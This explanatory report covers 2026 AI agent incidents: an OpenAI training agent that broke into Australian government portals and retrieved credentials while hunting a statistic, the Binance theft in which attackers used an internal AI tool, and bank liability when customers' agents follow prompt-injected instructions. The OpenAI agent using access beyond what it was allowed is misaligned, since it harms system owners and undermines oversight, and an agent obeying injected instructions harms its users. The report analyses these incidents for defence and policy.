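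| Victorian Department of Health | Used an access key that someone had left exposed | Report settings and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics through outside services, and failed to get past access controls | Material that appears to have been public |

OpenAI says the agents did not access anyone's medical or crime records. It also says that whether the Victorian data should have been open to them depends on that agency's access policies.

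The model's behavior explains much more of this case than of the Drift theft. No thief was involved, and OpenAI's account mentions no hidden text misleading the agent. A person who couldn't find a published figure would normally give up or write to the agency, and a well-behaved model would have said the figure was unavailable. But a more capable model is not necessarily safer, since a weaker one might never have found the flaw.

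OpenAI's arrangements also mattered, because the model could reach live websites even though it was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI could have done much of this training on saved copies of public web pages, which would have given the model no government server to break into. However, a model trained on saved pages gets less practice with search forms and with pages that change. OpenAI has since tightened network restrictions, expanded monitoring and introduced controls on live internet access.

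Services Australia had a serious flaw in a public website, which a criminal could also have used. In 2024 the national auditor had found the agency's arrangements for managing cybersecurity incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

### Who knew, and when

The times in this table are Australian. Most come from Information Age, but two of the September dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarizes reporting by the *Guardian*.

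| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's cybersecurity team finds the email |
| September 14 | The team starts checking whether the flaw is real |
| September 15 | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity |
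| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have learned of it |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| September 24 | News outlets report the government's public account |

As many as 54 of the 83 days between the intrusion and the email passed before OpenAI recorded what had happened, and at least 29 passed afterwards. The first delay was a failure of monitoring. After other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, OpenAI searched billions of past training and evaluation runs for other victims and found the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI might not have looked if the Hugging Face break-in hadn't happened.

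The second delay was deliberate. OpenAI says it wanted to complete its investigation so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even after waiting, it gave an inaccurate account. In its September 10 email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its September 28 statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in those 18 days, or the email may have been wrong when it was sent. Either way, an agency that believes its credentials are safe has no reason to replace them.

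OpenAI's security team knew by August 12 and wrote the email, but the public record doesn't show who first spotted the intrusion, whether an automatic alert went off in June, who decided to wait, or when senior executives found out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said Altman did not mention the intrusion, so it is unclear whether Altman knew about it.

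### An email to a stranger

OpenAI sent its five-paragraph email to an inbox where the public reports security problems. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, although it had security analysts working around the clock. The email described a "security vulnerability" and reported no access to personal information, so it would have looked much like an ordinary tip about a flaw that could let someone in, even though an agent had already entered the portal. Staff followed the normal steps for such a tip and first tested whether the flaw existed.

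The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found a similar problem higher up in government. The government had tested its procedures for malicious attacks but had not designed them for this kind of event. Officials weren't sure how new the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the technical repair.

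When an assistant leaks data inside a company, the company can usually switch it off, read its logs and call the supplier. Even in the Drift theft, which exposed hundreds of companies, Salesloft had a list of its customers and could cancel the stolen tokens. Services Australia had none of these options. It had issued the agent no credential, so it had nothing to revoke, and it had no contract covering the agent's work that specified whom OpenAI should notify or how soon.

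The evidence was also split between the two organizations, so neither could check the full story alone. OpenAI had the record of what the model tried and why, and Services Australia had whatever its server had logged. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, but 12 days passed before the agency asked for details. An emergency contact on each side would have been a simple fix for this delay and would not have required a better model, but it would not have helped with the 54 days before OpenAI noticed anything.

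### Who has to report such an incident

Probably none of the three reporting laws that people might expect to apply would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Would this incident count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's notifiable data breach scheme | The organization that holds the personal information tells the privacy regulator and the people affected | As soon as practicable, with up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | Probably not, if the agent reached no personal information |
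| California's SB 53 | The developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Probably not, because the harm was far too small |
| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer tells the state | 72 hours | No, because the law takes effect in January 2027, and a similar incident after that probably wouldn't count either |

The Australian scheme covers breaches of personal information that are likely to cause someone serious harm. It does not cover aggregate spending figures. If the agent had taken patient records, Services Australia would have had to report the breach, but it did not know about the intrusion until OpenAI told it. The scheme does not require the intruder to report, presumably because intruders are usually criminals.

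Most of the agency's reported breaches are very different from this incident. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency's breaches from malicious or criminal acts rose from seven in 2022–23 to 82 in 2024–25, mainly because customers gave their login details to impostors. The agency may get powers to make outside organizations quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers. Those powers would help when a hospital loses Medicare numbers, but would not obviously apply to a developer whose agent took source code.

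**California's SB 53** requires reports of a "critical safety incident". This broadly means death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage), or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare case, and OpenAI describes a model looking for a statistic and doesn't mention it hiding from its developer. California officials said that even the much larger Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

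**New York's RAISE Act** also covers critical safety incidents, with a threshold much like California's. It will apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

If the incident had counted under these laws, OpenAI would have had to report it by August 27 in California (15 days from August 12) and by August 15 in New York (72 hours). The California deadline fell 14 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, and the New York deadline fell 26 days before. But under both laws, the report goes to an American state. Neither requires the developer to warn the organization whose server its agent has entered, which is the one that can fix the vulnerability.

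Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI notified EU authorities of that incident, though GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

For now, companies largely decide for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). That is more than any of these laws would have required, and OpenAI deserves some credit for it. But the cases are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose where to search and which cases to publish. A developer that never searched its old runs would have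 nothing to publish and would look safer than OpenAI.

### Canberra's response

Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). He called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). By the end of September he was also describing OpenAI as "constructive and open" (The Queenslander, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*). The PM&C review similarly found that OpenAI was constructive after its first contact, but that the timing and method of that contact were "inadequate".

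OpenAI hasn't disputed this. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 that the hacks should not have happened and that the response was not "good enough". The company promised an Australian task force and credits to pay for government security work. It calls the intrusion a new kind of cyber incident, which is fair, but it could still have phoned the agency in August.

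On November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behavior and of cyber incidents caused by agents. This creates no duty and sets no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Albanese went further the same day, promising a regulator and binding standards for companies with the most advanced models. The standards would include independent evaluation, security controls during development and rapid notification of incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government plans to legislate in 2027. Covering development matters because OpenAI had not released this model, so rules limited to public products would not have applied to it.

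Legislators will have to decide what counts as an incident. A threshold based on harm, like California's, does not cover the Medicare portal case. A duty to report any unauthorized access would clearly cover Services Australia, but it would be harder to apply to the other three bodies. The Victorian agency might not know whether it meant its key to be public, and a failed attempt to access the Institute of Health and Welfare might or might not count. A developer with billions of runs to search could send a regulator more of these cases than it could review. One workable rule would require developers to notify a system's owner within days whenever an agent has run commands or used credentials on it without permission, and to send the regulator a periodic summary of the doubtful cases.

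They will also have to decide what to punish. In September the government said it would pursue criminal charges if possible but had not determined who was legally responsible. Hacking offenses generally depend on what a person intended, and OpenAI says the intrusion was unintentional. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the review therefore raised options for a "failure to prevent" offense. Such an offense would typically make a company liable for inadequate precautions even if nobody there intended the result. That would give developers a strong reason to keep experimental agents off the live internet.

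It could also discourage the kind of search that found this case. OpenAI searched its old runs voluntarily, and a company that expects prosecution for whatever it finds may prefer not to look. Penalties that are lighter for incidents a developer finds and promptly reports, and heavier for concealment or for failing to monitor at all, would reduce this problem. The PM&C review aims for both cooperation and "meaningful consequences", and such a distinction is probably the most realistic way to get them.

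## The Binance theft: an internal AI tool in the attackers' hands

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, a large exchange where customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrency. It may be the largest financial theft ever, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The hackers had spent months getting into employees' computers, and on October 20 they used one of Binance's AI tools to help them get from one engineer's computer to two others. People planned this attack and the AI tool played a part in one step, whereas in the Medicare case an agent broke in without anyone asking it to.

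Most public information about the theft comes from Binance. In its first notice, *Security Incident Update*, published early on October 30, Binance suspected a single engineer's laptop. The fuller report that Binance (2026) published on November 3 describes a much longer campaign. Binance calls these findings initial and is withholding some technical details so that others can't use them to plan attacks.

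### A tampered download and a fake job

In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. He used a search engine to find it and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install software. Binance's security team noticed the anomaly, replaced his computer and changed the related credentials, but the hackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were.

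According to the headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, the theft was due to "vibe coding", or having an AI write software from plain-language descriptions. Binance's account doesn't support that. The engineer wanted an AI coding tool, but the harmful program was the installer, and the same trick works with any software people search for.

In September, the hackers contacted a second engineer on a real job platform, where his profile mentioned his experience at Binance. Someone posing as a project director arranged two interviews, one with a supposed HR representative and one with the supposed chief executive of a fake company. The HR interviewer appeared on live video and shared a social media account with personal photos. The engineer then received a programming assignment and downloaded it to his work computer. Malicious code ran as he set up the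 assignment, and Binance's security software didn't detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

### From an engineer's computer to the wallets

On October 20, the hackers used this second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to reach the computers of two engineers who worked on the wallets. On one of those computers, they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packages for running programs on a company's servers. Nine days later, they entered one of these engineers' computers and used the stolen credentials to start a container with their own script in it, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). From there they could send requests to Binance's signing service.

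Cryptocurrency is recorded at addresses on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Moving it requires a valid digital signature, which is made with a secret number called a private key. An exchange keeps some of its cryptocurrency in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that it can pay customers quickly. When a customer asks to withdraw cryptocurrency, the exchange checks the request, and its signing service then signs the transfer.

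The hackers sent their own requests to the signing service, outside the normal withdrawal process, and it signed them. Heffernan (2026) reports in *Binance* that TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, found that Binance's wallets had produced valid signatures for the attacker on one blockchain after another. Because the hackers did not need to steal a key, Binance's early statement that it had found no evidence of a leaked key was less reassuring than it sounded.

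Binance protected its Ethereum hot wallet with multi-party computation, which splits control of the key among several computers so that none of them can sign alone. This mainly protects the key, though it resembles segregation of duties. If all the computers accept whatever the same service sends them, they check a payment no more independently than one agent holding three credentials would. Binance is now reviewing its "signing policy coverage", which suggests gaps in its rules for what the service could sign.

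### Why suspending withdrawals did not stop the theft

Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets sent the hackers 233.46 million XRP. Other wallets sent about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP (all three are cryptocurrencies). An internal alert about large transfers then reached Binance's staff, who began investigating. Another wallet sent 18,270 bitcoin.

The hackers also used EIP-7702, a feature of the Ethereum blockchain that lets an account give a smart contract (a program on the blockchain) permission to act for it. They used the signing service to give their own contract this permission over a Binance wallet. The contract could then move assets without further approval from Binance, so suspending withdrawals after that could not stop it.

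Binance did not control the Ethereum blockchain, so to cancel the permission it had to sign a new transaction and put it on the blockchain. Salesforce, by contrast, could cancel the stolen Drift tokens in its own system. The split key made signing slower because nobody had a single key to sign with, and the team had to develop a special procedure during the theft. Knight Capital's staff also had to work out how to stop a system while it was losing money. The last unauthorized transfer went through at 23:56, and Binance cleared the permission at 00:10, about four hours after the first transfer.

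### What is known about the AI tool

Published accounts of the report describe the tool in about a sentence each. EconoTimes, Radar Digital and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, all report that the hackers used the tool on October 20 to reach the two wallet engineers. None of them explains what the tool was for, what it could access or whose permissions it used. Constantin also writes that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but this overstates its role, because in the article's own timeline they reached the signing service nine days later with stolen credentials.

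Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques. This could mean that they altered the tool, or only that they used it from an infected computer. How much a better model would have helped depends on what actually happened:

- The tool may have had standing access to many engineers' computers, perhaps to run tests on them. The hackers could then have used it to reach any of those computers, and the main mistake was giving it that much access.
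- The tool may have had delegated access and used only the second engineer's permissions. In that case, those permissions already extended to his colleagues' computers, or to something that ran on them, such as shared code.
- The hackers may have planted instructions in material that the tool read while it was working for the wallet engineers. This would be prompt injection, as in EchoLeak, and a better model might have resisted it.

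A cautious model might have helped even with the first two by asking why an engineer suddenly wanted something from the wallet team's computers. But the request would have come from a real employee's account, and engineers often have good reasons for unusual requests. If the hackers had changed the tool's software or copied its credentials, the model's judgment would not have mattered.

A shared tool can also expose a small, well-protected team to everyone else's mistakes. Suppose 200 engineers each have a 1% chance per year of getting malware on their computers, and three of them work on the wallets. If hackers can reach the wallet team only by infecting one of those three, their chance of doing so in a year is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If all 200 use an AI tool that can open any user's computer, one infection anywhere is enough, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The inputs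 are invented, and the results hold only if infections are independent and hackers can always exploit the tool. A company that reviews only what each engineer can access would miss this risk, because the computers are connected through the tool.

### Was the AI tool the only new thing?

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, argues that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. He describes the rest as classic methods, none of which "required a model": a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission.

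The second half of this claim is well supported. Criminals used fake recruiters and stolen credentials long before language models, and the Drift thieves needed only copied tokens. Binance also says it stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026, and it lists fraudulent job interviews and disguised developer tools among the usual techniques. Constantin notes that security experts have warned that such groups may be using AI in cryptocurrency thefts. A language model isn't required for these techniques but could make them easier, for example by helping to write a fake company's website or a recruiter's messages. No public evidence shows whether the hackers used a model in this way at Binance.

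The claim that the tool was the *only* novelty is weaker. Segal's list leaves out the blockchain permissions, which kept the theft going after Binance suspended withdrawals. Binance calls the use of these permissions an "advanced transaction-authorisation method", and it did more to prolong the theft than anything the AI tool is known to have done. The tool's role may also have been less new than it sounds. If the tool simply had access to too many computers, the hackers used it much as they might have used any program for managing employees' machines remotely.

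Segal has a commercial interest in the subject because Cybore developed a system for detecting suspicious activity during Zoom calls, but his advice does little to sell it. He says there is no reliable way to recognize a fake employer, and that anyone who offers one is guessing. He recommends running strangers' code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. This would have contained the coding assignment even if the engineer suspected nothing.

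### What the organization could have done differently

The token found on October 20 let anyone who held it start a program with access to the signing service. Evidently, either Binance did not require a second person to approve that deployment, or the stolen credentials were enough to get past the requirement. A second person's check might have stopped the hackers' container, as it might have caught Knight Capital's faulty installation. That person would have to actually review the deployment, and do so on a different computer, since the hackers had already reached two of the wallet engineers.

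Binance's response to the June infection was sensible but limited. Replacing the computer and changing the credentials removed the hackers' access, but they still knew who worked on the wallets. The report's entry for June mentions no wider step, such as warning the engineer's colleagues that someone might target them or cutting back what their computers could reach. In hindsight, the infection looks like the start of a campaign, but at the time it was one of many. There were fifty-seven cases by early November, more than one a week, and a security team can't reorganize the company after each of them. It could, however, have a stricter rule for the few people whose computers could give attackers access to the money.

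Segal's third organizational point is that an employee who begins to suspect a coding test has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting that they used a company laptop to interview for another job. Segal says he doesn't know whether this happened at Binance. The second engineer may never have noticed anything wrong.

The incentive to keep quiet exists in any company and is an ordinary principal-agent problem, with an employee as the agent. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that a strange assignment infected his laptop, and an infection would cost the company $10 million on average. His report is then worth $200,000 to the company. But he is sure to face an awkward conversation if he reports it, and there is a 98% chance that nothing happens if he keeps quiet.

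Segal proposes that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report that they ran something they shouldn't have while job hunting. The promise takes almost nothing to make, and he says hardly any company has made it. It may not be enough by itself, because a manager who learns that someone wants to leave can pass them over for a promotion without calling it a punishment. Employees would have more reason to trust the promise if the security team could investigate the laptop without telling their manager about the interview, but it would still help only when an employee suspects something.

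### The aftermath

By November 3, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about 45% of the stolen assets, or $2.85 billion. Radar Digital points out that frozen assets have not necessarily been returned to their owners. Binance promised to cover customers' losses with its own money and SAFU, its emergency fund. By October 31, it had replaced 98% of the affected tokens.

Many customers still took their money out, withdrawing a net $4.72 billion after the theft, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026). Smith (2026) reported in *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* that customers were still unable to withdraw six tokens, including Litecoin, on November 6. Binance aimed to restore those withdrawals on November 13, two weeks after the theft, so its promise to cover losses was less useful to customers who needed the money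 sooner.

The FBI said North Korea was responsible and calls the hacking operation TraderTraitor. The FBI observed the thieves converting the stolen assets mainly into ether, Ethereum's currency. North Korea denies involvement, and no court has ruled on the matter.

Binance rebuilt the affected wallet system and its internal AI tools and replaced devices. It also disabled credentials connected to the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. It is spending more on AI-enabled detection and planning a security research fund, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. Better detection might have caught the September malware or the movement between computers in October. It would have helped less on the night of the theft, when staff got an early alert but had no quick way to cancel the blockchain permissions. Detection software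 also needs broad access to employees' computers, so Binance will have to limit and protect that access.

As of November 3, Binance planned to have independent experts review its findings but had not given a date. One of the most useful things they could publish is a description of the AI tool's permissions, because other companies can't check their own tools for a weakness that nobody has described.

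### If the tool had been perfectly obedient

If the tool had run on a model that always did exactly what its user asked and ignored any instructions hidden in files, the model would have resisted prompt injection. But the hackers were using an engineer's computer and account, so it would have carried out their requests as if they came from the engineer. The measures in the table could have helped with any model.

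| Measure | What it could have stopped | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running outsiders' code only on a disposable virtual machine | The malware in the coding assignment | Employees have to do it every time |
| Keeping the AI tool off other employees' computers | The move to the wallet engineers, if the tool had such access | The tool can't do maintenance across a team |
| A second person's approval for new programs in the wallet system | The hackers' container | Urgent repairs take longer |
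| Checking each signing request against an approved withdrawal or internal transfer | The transfers and the blockchain permissions | Hackers must not be able to change the list of approvals |
| Keeping less money in hot wallets | Part of the loss | Large withdrawals may be slower |
| A rehearsed way to cancel blockchain permissions | Some of the later transfers | It comes too late for the first ones |

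The check on signing requests looks the most valuable, because it would work however the hackers got in. Heffernan also recommends setting fixed limits on what each key may authorize and checking them separately from the signer. The article also discusses post-quantum cryptography, which would not have helped, since nobody broke a key. Bank-World's payment tool had the same weakness on a small scale, since it sent money without checking whether the manager had approved it. The signing service could also have refused to give outside contracts any permission over a wallet, because ordinary withdrawals don't need it. Suspending withdrawals would then have been much more effective.

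A simple limit on outgoing money would be easier to build, but it would also delay customers' withdrawals. At $100 million an hour, the hackers could have taken about $400 million in four hours instead of $6.34 billion, provided they couldn't get around the limit with blockchain permissions. But the $4.72 billion that customers withdrew after the theft would have taken about 47 hours to pay out, and a delay that long could make already nervous customers panic. A limit that applied only to transfers without a matching customer request would avoid most of the delay.

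Binance could require the AI tool to get a computer owner's approval before connecting to that computer on someone else's behalf. The request would have to appear somewhere the first engineer's computer couldn't control, such as the owner's phone. Engineers who get ten of these requests a day will probably start approving them without looking, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, so the tool should rarely need such access.

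## US banks and their customers' agents: who bears the loss

Binance promised to cover its customers' losses from the October theft, but US banks have been less willing to cover money that a customer's own AI agent sends to the wrong place. In October and November 2026, several of the largest banks restricted outside agents, and several changed their terms to make customers responsible for what the agents do. Federal law limits such terms for personal accounts. Companies have much weaker protection, so a company that gives an agent its bank login will probably pay for most of the agent's mistakes.

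### Blocks in October, new terms in November

Some customers give an agent their username and password so that it can do their banking. The agent then logs in as the customer would, which goes against most banks' rules. Concern that agents could move large amounts of idle cash out of bank deposits grew when Meta launched a personal assistant, Muse, in September, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*.

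In mid-October, Bank of America said it was limiting agents' access to deposits until it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorizes. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until it finished its own tools for protecting customers. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can give certain services read-only access to their account data. On October 27, Royal Bank of Canada told customers that it was blocking personal agents over concerns about fraud and consumer harm (PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026)). *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) also lists Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and the broker Schwab among the firms restricting agents.

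Most of the new terms followed in November. Citi now treats everything an agent does as the customer's own act, even if somebody hacks the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). PNC and Citizens made similar changes. Wells Fargo's terms took effect on November 24.

A bank that blocks agents still has reason to write rules about their mistakes. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks much like the customer, so some agents will get past the block.

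### What Wells Fargo's customers agreed to

Wells Fargo's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), describes the change mildly, saying that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you" and that the bank may restrict or block some tools.

The new Section 15 of Wells Fargo's agreement is firmer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes it as treating an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Wells Fargo also says it does not monitor or review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated an agent's inputs, as in prompt injection. The section covers online, mobile and business banking, with about 70 million digital customers. It defines an agent so broadly that a scheduled bookkeeping script might count.

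Customers must also cut off an agent's access themselves, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. Until they notify the bank, they remain responsible for what the agent does. Suppose a company stops using an agent in March but forgets to tell Wells Fargo. If the agent still has a working password and pays an old invoice again in May, the company is responsible for that payment under these terms.

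On authorization, the new section mostly extends to software a rule Wells Fargo already had for people. Under the May 2026 version of its *Online Access Agreement*, a customer can appoint a "delegate" to use an account, and the delegate's transactions count as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend".

However, a delegate has their own username and password, and the customer can limit some delegates to viewing the account. An agent that uses the owner's password can do anything the owner can, and the bank's records may not show which of them made a payment. Section 15 lets Wells Fargo require customers to register their agents. If it gave each registered agent its own login with its own limits, customers could give each agent only the access it needs, and the bank would have a better audit trail.

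### When a bank has to refund a consumer

Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when electronic payments were new. Regulation E, which implements it, covers most electronic transfers from personal accounts, including those made with debit cards and payment apps, but generally not wires. A transfer is "unauthorized" if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

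How much of an unauthorized transfer the consumer bears depends mainly on how quickly they report it:

| When the consumer tells the bank | The most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that someone has stolen their card or login | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | No limit on transfers after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented |

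A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits, so the $50 cap still applies if a thief uses a debit card with the PIN written on it. In a lawsuit, the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. A bank's terms can't waive any of the customer's rights under the Act, which is presumably why Wells Fargo makes its rules on liability "subject to applicable law or regulation".

But if a consumer gives someone a card or login, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized, and so aren't protected, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. Under the regulation's official commentary, this is true even when the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. For example, if a man lends his brother a debit card to buy groceries and the brother buys a television, the man bears the cost. For the same reason, consumers might be liable for their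 AI agents' mistakes, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks.

### A misread bill, a dishonest seller and a hijacked agent

Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank login and tells it to pay an electrician $120. The agent misreads her message and pays $1,200. If the electrician refuses to return the extra $1,080, the customer probably bears the loss, because she gave the agent the login.

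The customer could object that the exception covers giving a login to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization, and that software is neither. But the company that runs the agent is an organization, so the bank can argue that she gave the login to that company. If the agent is just a tool, like a web browser, she made the payment herself.

Next, the agent finds her a phone for $600 and pays a seller who never sends it. She authorized the purchase, as she would have if the seller had deceived her in person. Her chance of a refund depends on how the agent paid. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. Federal law lets her dispute a credit card charge for goods that never arrived. Regulation E gives her no such right with a debit card,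 although the card network's rules may allow a chargeback, which reverses the payment.

The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the major card networks give customers more protection than federal law requires, and that the fees they charge merchants help pay for it. An agent looking for a lower price may avoid those fees by using a newer payment system that has fewer protections, such as one based on a digital currency. The customer might save $10 on the price of the phone but lose her best chance of recovering the $600.

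Her position is stronger if a thief breaks into the agent provider's computers, copies her login and uses it to take $3,000. She gave her login to the provider, not to the thief, so this is probably an unauthorized transfer. If she reports it within two business days, she loses at most $50. Citi's term about hacked agents can't take away that protection, even if she agreed to it.

It is harder to say who bears the loss when the thief uses prompt injection. Suppose the thief sends her an email with hidden instructions, and her agent follows them and transfers the $3,000. The bank can argue that the agent made the transfer using a login she had given it, while she can argue that the thief made it through the agent, without her authority. Both arguments are reasonable, and who bears $2,950 of the loss depends on which one a court accepts. Finance lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer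 protection law and lead to litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

A better model would help with the misread bill and the hidden instructions, and perhaps with the dishonest seller, but not with a login that a thief copies from the provider. Consumer law therefore protects customers most in the one case where the model is irrelevant, and customers bear the loss when the model makes a mistake.

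### Why a company's account is different

Regulation E does not cover business accounts. Article 4A, which has no $50 cap, governs wires and most other transfers that a company tells its bank to make. It is part of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted.

If the company authorized the payment, it bears the loss. This includes payments by anyone whose actions bind the company under the ordinary law of agency, such as a treasurer. Even if nobody at the company authorized the payment, the company usually bears the loss when all of these are true:

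- The bank and the company had agreed on a security procedure, such as a password plus a code from a phone.
- The procedure was "commercially reasonable".
- The bank followed it in good faith, along with any written limits the company had set on its payments.

A judge decides whether a security procedure is commercially reasonable by looking at the company's size and usual payments, what it asked for, what else the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. Two cases from before AI agents show how much this decision matters.

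In 2009 thieves withdrew about $589,000 from the account of Patco Construction, a company in Maine. The company's bank had set its system to ask security questions for almost every payment, which gave malicious software more chances to record the answers. The system also rated the thieves' payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the ratings. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable.

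In 2010 thieves sent $440,000 to Cyprus from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company. Its bank, BancorpSouth, had offered a procedure in which one employee enters a payment and another approves it. Choice had turned this down, and in 2014 an appeals court ruled for the bank.

A company that accepts the two-person procedure can still lose its benefit by giving an agent both logins, because the same model then enters and approves the payment. The bank has still followed the procedure, since it received both an entry and an approval, so the company will probably bear the loss.

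Under Wells Fargo's May 2026 agreement, any requirement for two signatures, for example on checks, does not apply to electronic transfers, so one authorized representative can make a transfer alone. A finance director who relies on the two-signature rule for checks may not realize that an agent using one employee's login can transfer money without a second signature.

Banks can't contract out of the main rules in Article 4A either. If Wells Fargo used a poor security procedure, a clause that treats every agent's payment as authorized might not protect it. The Patco ruling also suggests that a bank takes a risk by ignoring signs of fraud, whatever its monitoring terms are. But neither point helps a company whose agent logs in properly and makes an ordinary-looking payment to the wrong account.

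### When a company's agent pays the wrong supplier

Suppose a company's agent receives a forged invoice for $40,000 with a real supplier's name and a thief's account number. The agent pays by wire, and the thief empties the account the next morning. The table shows who would probably bear the loss under different arrangements.

| What happened | Who probably bears the $40,000 |
|---|---|
| The company had authorized the agent to pay suppliers | The company |
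| The agent ignored a $5,000 limit that existed only in its instructions | The company |
| The company had given its bank a written $5,000 limit, and the bank ignored it | The bank |
| A thief copied the agent's login, and the bank followed a reasonable procedure | The company, unless it can prove that the thief got in through neither its people nor its systems |
| A thief copied the agent's login, and the bank skipped the procedure | The bank |

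The mismatch between the name and the account number doesn't help the company much, because under Article 4A the receiving bank can generally rely on the number if it doesn't know that the two conflict. The company might recover the money from whoever received it, since the law generally lets someone reclaim a payment made by mistake. This is much more likely to succeed when the agent has confused two honest suppliers than when it has paid a thief.

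The company could also try to recover its loss from the agent's provider. Software contracts often cap what the provider owes, sometimes at the fees the customer has paid. If the company pays $500 a month and the cap is a year's fees, it could recover at most $6,000, and only if it proved the provider was at fault.

Both spending limits in the table are $5,000, and they differ only in where the company set them. A limit in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows it, and the bank may never know about it. A limit that the bank has accepted can stop the payment, and if the bank ignores it, the company has a good claim for a refund. A company should therefore set its agent's limits at the bank wherever the bank allows it, even if the model is very good.

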